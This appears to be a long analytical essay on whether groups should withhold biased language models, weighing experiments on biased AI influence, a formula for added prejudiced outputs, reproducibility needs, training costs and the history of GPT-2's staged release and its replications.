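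Experiments suggest that how people encounter a biased claim affects its influence. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. Some wrote about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, more than those of people who saw similar suggestions as static text.

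In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the system's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% of those where it matched.

Unlike the previous two results, those in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* concern stereotypes about social groups. Participants chose personality traits for men and women with the help of character descriptions from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Descriptions that fitted gender stereotypes amplified the participants' bias, and those that challenged the stereotypes reversed it. The objection fails because a model can influence people even when its sources are public. But that influence can also be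 for the better, a possibility missing from the argument for withholding.

### Warnings and human review

A group that knows its model is biased may not be able to rely on a warning to keep people from using it where the bias would hurt someone. In the autocomplete experiments, a warning did not reduce the change in participants' attitudes, whether they saw it before or after using the assistant. Most participants did not notice the bias or its influence on them.

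Human review did little better in the hiring experiment, even when the recommendations were severely biased. The trade news site HR Dive reports that bias fell by only 13% among participants who first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal subconscious prejudice. An employer can't rely on deleting names and other personal details either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when the input omits characteristics such as race and sex.

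These experiments tested people who were already using a biased system. A warning in a model card is mainly for developers choosing a model to build on, and a developer who reads that a model is unfit for hiring can pick another. Warnings are therefore more useful before someone builds a product than after. They do little for a job applicant who never sees the card, and someone who shares the weights may do so without the card.

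### Hosted models spread bias too

The third premise suggests that a developer who keeps the weights can prevent harm by supervising users. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safer, and the evidence on hiring supports this warning. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of invented applicants who differed only in name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each applicant. Each model judged 24,024 pairs in which one name was distinctively Black and the other distinctively White.

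In this test, keeping a model's weights private did not reliably make it fairer. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI hosted, was the only model to favour White names by a statistically significant margin. Its answer was yes for only the White applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The thirteen later models showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black names. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, had the largest racial gap, at 3.01 points. Claude 3 Haiku, which is hosted, had the largest gender gap, at 5.80 points in favour of women.

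Supervision is also less useful against bias than against misuse. A developer may notice an account that sends thousands of scam messages, but a biased ranking of applicants looks like any other ranking. To detect the bias, the developer would have to compare many decisions, often without knowing which group each applicant belongs to.

The developer of a hosted model can correct it for everyone. The racial gap in OpenAI's models went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and the 2026 model had no clear gap. But people with the weights can make their own corrections without waiting for the developer. The third premise is true, but it supports withholding only if the developer would find and fix the bias.

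### Publishing without endorsing

A group can publish a prejudiced model for study without endorsing its output, just as an archivist can catalogue a racist pamphlet without endorsing it. A group may still withhold a model because releasing it could look like approval, but a clear statement of purpose addresses most of that concern.

A disclaimer doesn't change what the model writes, so the group may still bear some responsibility for the consequences. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of language technology researchers thought professionals should be responsible for misuse of systems they had released. Some groups may refuse to help spread prejudice, even if their model would replace a worse one. That is a coherent moral position, but a group that holds it should say so and not present it as a finding that release would increase harm.

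### Calculating the added harm

The most serious objection to withholding a model is that similar models are already available. If so, someone else has already taken the irreversible step of releasing one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) used a version of this argument when OpenAI published the full GPT-2, noting that "motivated actors can still replicate results" without OpenAI's help.

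The argument works differently for bias. A determined attacker will search for an alternative, so it may be enough to show that one exists. Most people who spread bias by accident use whichever model is convenient. A group deciding whether to release a model therefore has to ask which model those people would otherwise have used and how biased it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that openness should be judged by how much it raises or lowers a risk relative to existing alternatives.

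For bias, the comparison is a short formula:

Added prejudiced outputs = *R* × (*p* − *q*) + *N* × *p*

Here *R* is the number of the new model's outputs that replace another model's, and *N* is the number that nobody would have produced without the release. The new model produces prejudiced outputs at rate *p*, and the model it replaces does so at rate *q*. If the total is negative, release prevents more prejudiced outputs than it adds.

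Suppose that the new model produces 1,000,000 replacement outputs and 100,000 new ones, and that 1.2% of its outputs are prejudiced. All these figures are invented. The result depends on the alternative:

| Alternative's rate (*q*) | Change from replaced outputs | Change from new outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | +2,000 | +1,200 | 3,200 more |
| 1.32% | −1,200 | +1,200 | No change |
| 1.5% | −3,000 | +1,200 | 1,800 fewer |

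Releasing the same model adds harm in the first row and prevents it in the last. Release breaks even when the replaced model's rate of prejudiced text is *p* × (1 + *N*/*R*), so the new model has to be somewhat less prejudiced than the old one to make up for the extra text it generates.

The result is only as reliable as the measured rates. The true rate for Kocur's model could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.0%. If the new model's range is the same and the alternative's rate is exactly 1.0%, release could do anything from preventing 5,600 prejudiced outputs to adding 23,000. The group should therefore test both models with the same prompts and judges. Published results can't replace these tests because they differ. Gao and colleagues found that recent models do not favour White names, but *BiasLab* cites an earlier study in which models favoured them in 85% of cases.

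Without the model, a person would sometimes do the same work. Gao and colleagues compare their results with a field experiment at 108 large American companies, in which applicants with distinctively White names had a callback rate 1.6 percentage points higher. GPT-3.5-turbo showed a larger gap and most later models a smaller one, though a model's one-word answers are only roughly comparable to real hiring. Text that replaces a person's work belongs in *R*, with that person's rate as *q*, because counting it as new would blame the model for prejudice that would have occurred anyway.

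### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives every prejudiced output the same weight. Bender and colleagues describe prejudiced language ranging from the phrase "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are normally men, to racial slurs. A model could write fewer prejudiced sentences than its predecessor and still do more harm if those sentences are worse, or if people use it for more serious purposes. A group can adjust for severity, as Mekky and colleagues did, but should publish the scale it used.

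The total also doesn't show who is hurt. An employer that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with Llama 3.1 8B would go from favouring White names to favouring Black ones. Subtracting one gap from the other would make this look like a large improvement, even though Llama's gap is bigger. Even if two employers' opposite biases cancelled out in the national figures, each would still turn people away unfairly.

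Many products can also inherit the faults of a single model. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) warns that thousands of applications may be built on one base model, which makes its harms hard to see and trace. An applicant rejected by one biased employer can normally apply to another, but if both employers use products built on the same model, the applicant may be rejected twice for the same reason. The formula counts this as two prejudiced outputs, just as it would if two different people had each been rejected once.

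Kapoor and colleagues call this dependence on one model a monoculture. They argue that open weights may reduce it, because developers can adapt an open model more freely, so their products may behave less alike. That seems plausible for developers who retrain the model, but many will use it unchanged. A group that expects its model to become a common base should hold it to a higher standard than the formula gives.

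### Open-weight models in 2026

By December 2026, anyone could download a model only a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each leading open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January at four months.

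For an ordinary English-language model, this makes the availability argument strong. Most people who might download it already have something at least as capable, so nearly all its outputs would replace another model's. Wider use of AI also strengthens the argument. eWeek's *Stanford Study* cites Society for Human Resource Management figures showing that the share of organisations using AI in human resources rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. An employer that switches from one model to another adds to *R*, while an employer that has not used one before adds to *N* unless the model takes over work that people did.

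If the new model is much weaker than those already available, few people will switch to it, and release will make little difference. A model better than any existing open one would attract far more users and probably lead to more new outputs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for the most intensive testing when an openly released model outperforms the best closed models.

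However, the three-month gap measures only capability, not *q*. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in prejudice, so a group still has to test the models its users would otherwise choose. According to the framework, most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats the extra risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unsettled.

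The argument that a new model adds little harm because similar ones already exist also gets weaker when many groups use it. Suppose ten groups publish equally prejudiced models, one after another. Each group after the first can truthfully say that its model mostly replaces a similar one, yet together they have made prejudiced models the only ones available. A group that could publish a better model with little extra effort shouldn't be reassured that its current one is no worse than the others.

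### When there is no real alternative

A comparison with the best English models means little to someone who writes in a language that those models handle badly. Nicholas and Bhatia explain that languages such as Amharic, Cherokee and Haitian Creole have too little digital text for developers to train large models on each one alone. Developers try to fill the gap with multilingual models, which are trained on many languages but mostly on English. These models can wrongly apply English assumptions to other languages. For instance, a model may associate the word for "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word, "uso", can be an insult. Such errors are harder to find and fix than errors in English.

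Commercial developers may have little reason to do better. Mozilla notes that te reo Māori has almost no commercial market, so a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has built its own speech models. Most outputs from the first good language model for such a language would be new. In another invented example, a model replaces 10,000 outputs from an alternative and generates 100,000 new ones. If 1.2% of its outputs are prejudiced, compared with 1.5% of the alternative's, it adds 1,170 prejudiced outputs despite its lower rate. The language's speakers may still want the model, because they would also get most of its benefit, which the formula doesn't count.

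Unusual training text can also leave a model without a close substitute. A modern chatbot is a poor substitute for Kocur's model of pre-1918 Polish, so the chatbot's lower rate of prejudice is weak evidence of how much harm release would add. The model may produce few outputs, though, because few people want nineteenth-century Polish, and those who do are likely to expect the opinions of the period.

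People may also trust a model because of who made it. Mozilla describes a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and code. A school or government office might adopt a model like that but reject an equally capable one from an unknown company. If such a model turned out to be prejudiced, its release would have spread the prejudice to places that the alternatives had not reached, and people there might be less inclined to question it because they trust its maker. A public body or well-known university should therefore be slower than an unknown group to assume that its model will just replace another.

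## Establishing what other researchers need

If a group withholds a model, other researchers can't check what the group has published about it. Comparing numbers of prejudiced outputs doesn't account for this. How much this drawback matters depends on what the group claimed.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts scientific claims about language models by the access each requires. The table below applies its reasoning to claims that a paper on a new model might make.

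| Claim in the paper | What a checker needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model can write a demeaning sentence about a group | Hosted access | One example proves it |
| Readers judged 3 of 32 sampled passages prejudiced | The sampled outputs and the definition of prejudice | Others can then read the passages and disagree |
| The model scores 70% on a benchmark | Weights and test code, or hosted access to a version that never changes | A different version may score differently |
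| The model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 60% of pairs | Weights and the test sentences | The test uses probabilities, which most hosted services hide |
| A particular direction in the model's internal numbers carries the bias | Weights | Hosted services return only text |
| The bias appeared early in training | Checkpoints | The final weights keep no record of earlier stages |
| The bias comes from the training text | Training data and weights, and code for a firm answer | Someone has to search the text, and ideally change it and retrain |
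| A new training method reduces bias | Code, data and enough computing power for several runs | A single run may differ by chance |

### Hosted access and saved outputs

Developers change hosted models, sometimes without announcing it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to judge whether a number was prime. Performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of each model.

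A hosted product also contains more than a language model. The developer may add hidden instructions to every prompt and filter the answers, so a low bias score may be due to the filter. Researchers who want to know how the product treats its users should test it with the filter on, but that test won't show what the model itself learned or how it would behave for a customer with different settings.

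Other tests, such as CrowS-Pairs, need the model's probabilities, so researchers can't run them on a service that returns only text. Asking a chatbot which of two sentences it prefers is a different test, which partly measures how well it answers questions. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model that still gave the probability of any word a user chose, though the original GPT-3 did.

A group that withholds a model's weights can still publish the outputs behind its findings. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which tests how well models propose research ideas, archives every raw response from the hosted models, so anyone can rerun the analysis and get the same numbers. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, treats its saved measurements as the reference because the hosted versions change over time. Saved outputs can't show whether a group chose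 its prompts fairly or how the model would have answered other prompts, but they let other researchers check how the group judged the outputs. Publishing them also adds little harm, since a few thousand samples contain a limited amount of prejudiced text, while the weights can produce any amount. Unless the samples contain personal details, a group that withholds a model because of bias has little excuse for withholding them too.

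### Why code and data do not replace weights

If a group offers its code and training data instead of the weights, researchers who try to rebuild the model will get a different one. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so the same code and data produce different weights with a different seed.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) measured how much a model's bias depends on the random seed used in training. They trained BERT, a masked language model, 25 times on the same text with the same settings, changing only the seed. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's chips.

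To test each model for gender bias, the researchers attached a small program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They trained this program five times for each model, because its training is partly random too. Each test sentence contains a pronoun and one of 60 occupations, as in "The engineer told the client that she would be late." For each occupation, the researchers scored how much more readily the system linked it with female pronouns than with male ones. They then correlated these scores with American statistics on the share of women in each job. A correlation of 0 means that the scores have no linear relation to the real proportions, and a correlation of 1 means that the scores rise with them along a straight line.

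The 25 models were about equally good at the task, with an accuracy of 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but their bias correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Suppose a paper had reported a correlation of 0.6, and an outsider used the published code and data to train a new model and got 0.2. The outsider couldn't tell whether the paper was wrong or the two training runs had differed. With the original weights, the outsider could repeat the test and check the reported figure.

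This variation also makes it easy to misjudge a remedy. Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 models a little further on text in which a program had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, a drop very unlikely to occur by chance (*p* = 0.001). But the corrected models' correlations still ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4, so a group comparing one ordinary model with one corrected model from a different run could have concluded that the remedy made things worse.

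They then trained another 25 models from scratch on the swapped text. The average was lower still, at 0.19, but the difference from the remedy that took less compute was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13) once they accounted for both the choice of seeds and the small number of occupations. If they had accounted only for the seeds, they would have got *p* = 0.005 and probably reported an improvement.

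Some of the variation may come from the tests themselves. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes. General performance was mostly stable across seeds, but bias scores varied widely. The researchers attribute this to small tests with poor items, such as CrowS-Pairs, and doubt that the models differed so much in prejudice. Winogender, the pronoun test in *The MultiBERTs*, also has faulty items. But Sellam and colleagues found that the seed had a large effect of its own on that test, so bad items probably don't explain all the variation. Either way, an outsider who retrains a model may not get the published score.

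Even the same command can give different results each time it is run. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records seven runs of one command in nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training small chat models. Their scores on a set of 22 general tests ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Four of the seven runs beat the target, which was GPT-2's score of 0.2565.

### Weights without the training data

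Releasing only the weights leaves the opposite gap. OpenAI eventually published the weights of the full GPT-2, but it never released the training text or any of the training code, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Researchers outside OpenAI can therefore prompt GPT-2 with "The woman worked as" and measure its completions, but they can't search the original text to see how often women appeared in it as prostitutes and how often as doctors.

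Without the training data, researchers may also be unable to trust an ordinary benchmark score. If the test questions were in the training text, the model may have memorised the answers, which Michaelov and colleagues warn can greatly change the results. The same could happen with a bias test that has been on the public web for years. Researchers can only tell whether a good score reflects this by checking the training data.

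Even with the training data, researchers can't be sure what caused a bias. Thaler and colleagues found a match between OLMo's training text and its output, which is good evidence that the text caused the bias, but the match could have other explanations, such as how the model handles rare words. To show that the text was the cause, researchers have to change it and train the model again, as Sellam and colleagues did by swapping the pronouns. To explain a bias fully, they therefore need the data, the code and enough money for several training runs, as well as the weights.

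### How often reproduction succeeds

All this access would matter less if published results were usually right. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, collected attempts to repeat published work under the same conditions as the original. They found 549 scores that someone had tried to obtain again. In 36 cases the attempt produced no score at all, for instance because the code didn't work. Of the remaining 513, just 77 matched the original exactly, which is 15%. (The review's own figure of 14.03% is 77 divided by all 549.)

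About two in five of the mismatched scores were within 1% of the original, though roughly a quarter were off by more than 5%. More worryingly, 59% of the 436 scores that differed were worse than the original, whereas chance alone should make about as many better as worse. Belz and colleagues could not explain this, but one possibility is that authors tend to publish their best run. The sample may also exaggerate the problem, because people are more likely to recheck a paper they already doubt.

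Hosted models have since made studies harder to repeat. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 69 papers that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five of those were complete enough to run. Two of the five reproduced the original results in part, and the other three did not appear to be reproducible.

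Attempts to reproduce most of these papers failed before the model mattered, because the code or data was missing or incomplete. A group that releases its weights with broken test code has therefore not done much to help others reproduce its results.

### When hosted models disappear

A developer can also retire a hosted model, and then nobody outside the company can repeat work that used it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, estimated how common this is in medicine by counting 8,931 uses of the 50 most popular models in the abstracts of papers published since 2022. In 42% of cases, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or planned to do so within two years. A third of the papers that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after the company had withdrawn it. Wolfrath and colleagues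 did not try to repeat any of the studies, so their figures measure how many are at risk.

OpenAI had scheduled GPT-3.5-turbo for retirement on 23 October 2026. It was the only one of the fourteen models in Gao and colleagues' hiring test that significantly favoured White names. If OpenAI kept to its schedule, outsiders can no longer check that finding by running the model.

The delay can be much shorter than two years. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) used fifteen hosted models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten were no longer available. Others can still check the analysis because the raw outputs were saved, but nobody can run the study again as designed.

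Michaelov and colleagues suggest that developers could fix this by letting researchers choose an exact version and promising to keep it available for a reasonable period. They knew of no developer that adequately assured researchers of both. A group that chooses hosted access partly to help science should make that promise, because otherwise the access may end before anyone has used it to check the paper.

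### EleutherAI's case for release

In a blog post explaining why it had set out to build an open model similar to GPT-3, EleutherAI made the best-known argument that withholding models prevents useful research. It argued that some safety research requires a large trained model, because certain abilities appear only at scale and because researchers who study a model's internal workings need the model itself. Few such researchers could afford to train one. EleutherAI also argued that GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so models of that size seemed safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived.

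EleutherAI also argued that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed others that the method worked, but it gave no calculation for that figure. This argument concerns well-funded groups that might build such a model to do harm, so it applies to bias much less directly than the argument about research does. However, EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

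Later work on bias supports the claim about research, because it required access that a service returning only text doesn't provide. Chen and colleagues needed exact word probabilities, Gadhia and colleagues needed checkpoints, and Li and colleagues had to change their models' internal numbers while the models ran.

Van der Wal and colleagues used EleutherAI's Pythia models, for which the collective had published the training data and 154 checkpoints per run. They tested checkpoints from across training and found that between steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000, the models learned to make words agree in gender. At about the same point, the models suddenly developed a strong preference for male words. Stereotypes like those in CrowS-Pairs increased more gradually. A developer who wanted to intervene during training would need to know this timing, and researchers could not have learned it from the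 finished model.

Hosted access has still produced valuable work on bias. Gao and colleagues used only yes-or-no answers to compare hosted and open models in their hiring test. That comparison may be the most useful result for an employer choosing a product. EleutherAI's argument is strongest for research into why a model is biased and how to correct it.

### Could a few vetted researchers do the work?

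A developer might accept all this and still object that the research does not require publishing the weights. It could give them to a few trusted teams, who would run the same tests without putting the model into general use. This is a reasonable answer for confirming a particular claim, such as a benchmark score, because one independent team with the weights can discover that the score is wrong.

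The developer may not have to share the weights. Michaelov and colleagues describe the National Deep Inference Fabric, a free American service that lets researchers examine the internal states of open-weight models on shared computers. A developer could build a similar service for a model it withholds. This would meet many of the needs in the table if the model stayed available and the developer did not restrict researchers' questions.

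Vetting works less well for open-ended research, because the developer decides who gets access. Solaiman points out that this leaves critical decisions with the releasing organisation and that large companies can punish dissent. A team that hopes to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. Its findings are also hard for others to check, so they have to trust the team instead of the developer.

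Nobody knows in advance who will think of the useful test. Bias affects many groups in many languages, and Solaiman's point that bias is more likely when few people have a say in a system's development probably applies to testing too. A small panel would probably include well-known laboratories but not an independent researcher like Kocur. Vetted access is a fair substitute when the group can list the claims that need checking, but a poor one when the aim is to find biases that nobody has thought of yet.

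### The cost of retraining

Withholding weights would harm research less if anyone could afford to train a similar model. Almost anyone can now afford to train a model as capable as GPT-2.

The usual figure for the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 is $43,000, an outside estimate at list prices. In the forum thread *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?*, participants first put the number of chips at 256, which would have made the total eight times as high, then corrected it to 32. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, values the computing for their own copy at about $50,000, so the estimate is plausible.

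Most of the later figures come from Karpathy's projects. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) summarises a run with a model as large as the full GPT-2. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports the cost of matching GPT-2 with the first version of nanochat, and Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* and the nanochat leaderboard give the 2026 times.

| Date | Calculation | Cost |
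|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 chips × 168 hours × $8 | $43,008 |
| July 2024 | 8 newer chips × 24 hours × $3.50 | $672 |
| October 2025 | 8 chips × 12 hours × $3 | $288 |
| January 2026 | 8 chips × 3.04 hours × $3 | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 chips × 1.80 hours × $3 | $43 |

By these figures, the cost fell by a factor of 1,000 in seven years. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a course text from October, gives $48 for a run of about two hours, which is consistent with them. Willison (2024) reported a lower figure of $20, but it is not comparable because it is for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights.

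The totals cover only a successful final run, not failed experiments, salaries or the work of collecting text, and the times for 2026 also exclude testing. The nanochat models match GPT-2's average score on the 22 tests, but Karpathy used a different design and different training text, so researchers can't use the models to check a published finding about GPT-2's own biases.

Kocur trained all three Polish models for about $104. Even the largest has less than a quarter as many weights as GPT-2. Others can train them for that price only because Kocur also published the training text, which would be much harder to collect again than the models are to train. Kocur used the same seed for all three, so it is unknown how much the estimated 1.2% rate of prejudice would change in another run. Someone could find out cheaply by retraining the models with different seeds, using the published text and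 code.

A small laboratory can still afford the next step up. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports training a model in the class of Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B for less than $5,090, using about 22,500 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards. Costs rise steeply beyond that. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million. Karpathy acknowledges that an $800 version of nanochat beats GPT-2 but falls far short of models like GPT-5.

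Even a researcher with $100 million could not reproduce most large models, because their developers rarely publish the full training data or methods. Some biases may appear only in large models, as EleutherAI says some abilities do, so a cheaper, smaller model could lack them. One expensive copy would also not show which biases come from the training method and which from the random seed. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because they could not afford to repeat larger runs. They mention another team that trained ten versions of a model with seven billion weights but had not made its checkpoints public.

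## Releasing in stages: GPT-2 in 2019

A group that is unsure about publishing a large model can publish smaller versions first and see what people do with them. This is called staged release, and OpenAI made it well known with GPT-2, which it trained in four sizes and published between February and November 2019.

In February, OpenAI published the smallest model and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, when it revised its decision to withhold the full model, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

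| Month | Weights in the published model | Share of full size | What the public still could not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The three larger models, the training text and the training code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | The two larger models, most of the training text and the training code |
| August | 774 million | 50% | The full model, most of the training text and the training code |
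| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Most of the training text and the training code |

Articles from early 2019 give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, because OpenAI had miscounted the weights.

### What OpenAI studied between stages

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, how soon others might publish copies, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It concluded that the second model carried more risk of misuse than the first but much less than the full one, and that many groups could already train something similar. It also began sharing the two largest models privately with partners in AI and security.

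By August, four institutions were working with OpenAI, which had drafted a legal agreement for sharing models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the generated text, the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting it, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists might use it. Only the University of Oregon was studying prejudice, with a series of "bias probes".

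In one group of readers in Cornell's study, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the 774-million-weight model in the same announcement. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI's monitoring had found several good uses, such as completing programmers' code, and no attempts at malicious use.

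Researchers at Cornell later asked people to rate, out of 10, the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-weight model got 6.07, the 774-million-weight model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The score rose by 0.65 points with the 774-million-weight model, released in August, and by only 0.19 more with the full model. In November OpenAI gave that small second increase as a reason for publishing the full model. Comparing the full model with the August one is a sound way to judge added harm, because anyone who wanted to deceive readers could already use the August model. But it also means that withholding the full model after August protected readers from very little.

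The other results were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and it produced synthetic propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI considered this too low for use without human judgment and other evidence, and had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector that is wrong about 5% of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million comments written by people.

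OpenAI never said what result would have stopped the next stage. In August it said that a partner's findings or misuse of the latest model could change its plan, but it set no threshold for credibility, detection or bias, so it's hard to tell whether the studies determined the schedule.

### How much of the reason was bias

OpenAI mentioned bias once in its February announcement, when it expressed fear that people would use such models to generate biased language. It said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It did not discuss how stereotyped output might affect someone who used GPT-2 in good faith.

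By August, OpenAI's stated reason no longer mentioned bias. OpenAI published a report on the release that month, and VentureBeat quotes it as citing "concerns about the larger models being misused" to explain why it had not released all four sizes together. Bias was still a subject of research, alongside detection and misuse. In November, OpenAI included bias in its findings, saying that AI researchers needed standards for studying it. Nothing in these announcements suggests that a finding about bias delayed any stage.

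GPT-2 is therefore a weak precedent for withholding a model because of dataset bias. Misuse was the main reason and bias a minor one.

OpenAI tested GPT-2 for some gender, racial and religious biases and used the findings to write a model card. It called the evaluation qualitative and said the tests were not comprehensive. The November announcement describes results from Cornell and Middlebury but none from Oregon, and it gives no rates of prejudiced output.

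In GPT-2's model card, which Hugging Face quotes on its page for the model, OpenAI warned that such models reflect the biases of the systems they were trained on. It advised against using them in products that interact with people unless the developer first studied the biases relevant to that use. OpenAI also reported that the probes found no statistically significant difference between the two largest models. If the two were equally biased, bias was no reason to withhold the full model once the 774-million-weight one was public. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, especially with probes that OpenAI considered incomplete.

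Outside researchers studied bias more systematically. In September, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, The Register (2019) reported on work by Sheng and colleagues. Sheng told the site that researchers knew language models were biased but lacked systematic ways to measure the bias. Staged release helped by letting outsiders test smaller versions months before they could have the full model.

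### What outsiders could learn without the full model

In May, OpenAI also published roughly two million texts generated by GPT-2, about 250,000 from each of the four model sizes in each of two settings. In one setting the model sampled words from its whole vocabulary, and in the other only from the most probable words. This let anyone read text from the full model six months before its release.

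Publishing samples of the models' output was probably the most useful step for bias research. A researcher could collect every sample that mentioned a nurse, count how often the next pronoun was "she", and see whether the stereotype was stronger in larger models. But the samples were fixed, so researchers couldn't try their own prompts on the full model or run a test like CrowS-Pairs. Groups that people seldom write about would also appear in few samples.

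OpenAI also published a list of the 1,000 most frequent web sources in the training text, which shows which sites the model learned from but not what they published about people. It released a sample of the text as well, which Gokaslan and colleagues put at 260,000 documents, about 3% of the 8 million pages. By comparing the sample with GPT-2's outputs, a researcher could check roughly whether the model exaggerated the stereotypes in its training text, at least for common occupations. Thaler and colleagues later made that comparison properly for OLMo, using the full training text.

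### Connor Leahy's unpublished copy

OpenAI could keep the full model's capabilities from the public only until someone else published an equivalent. In August it said it had spoken with "more than five groups" that had replicated GPT-2 (VentureBeat reported five). None of them had released a full-size model. OpenAI didn't name the groups, and it said that discussing proprietary systems candidly was difficult.

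Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich, had come close to replicating GPT-2. He had trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on computers that Google lent him for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the work took 200 hours and that other costs came to €600 to €800. He promised to publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

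Several people tried to persuade Leahy not to publish. Three OpenAI employees, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked with Leahy for about an hour. Leahy found them respectful and learned more about the possible dangers, but still intended to publish. A later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, changed Leahy's mind.

Leahy still did not believe that GPT-2 was especially dangerous, and stood by most of the original case for release. The new argument was that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and researchers needed to agree before then on how to treat each other's safety concerns. If a group that delayed a release for further testing could expect to be ridiculed or beaten to publication by a rival, every group would have a reason to hurry. Leahy wanted delay to become normal even when the concern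 behind it later proved mistaken.

The copy also turned out to be poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares the two models' perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (a word that depends on a long passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest model. It had the right number of weights, but Leahy had trained it with different settings and made mistakes in the first evaluation, such as letting test text mix with training text.

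Leahy still withheld the model, because someone might have used it as a head start towards a better one and publishing it would have undermined the argument for cooperation. Leahy called the decision mostly symbolic. That seems right, because a model this weak could have added little to what people could already download. The case casts some doubt on OpenAI's count of replications, since Leahy too had believed the model was a replication until OpenAI helped test it.

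### The copy that Gokaslan and Cohen published

About two months later, within days of OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published the weights of OpenGPT-2, their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from Ai2 and the University of Washington, and Google again supplied the computing power. Gokaslan and Cohen reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests.

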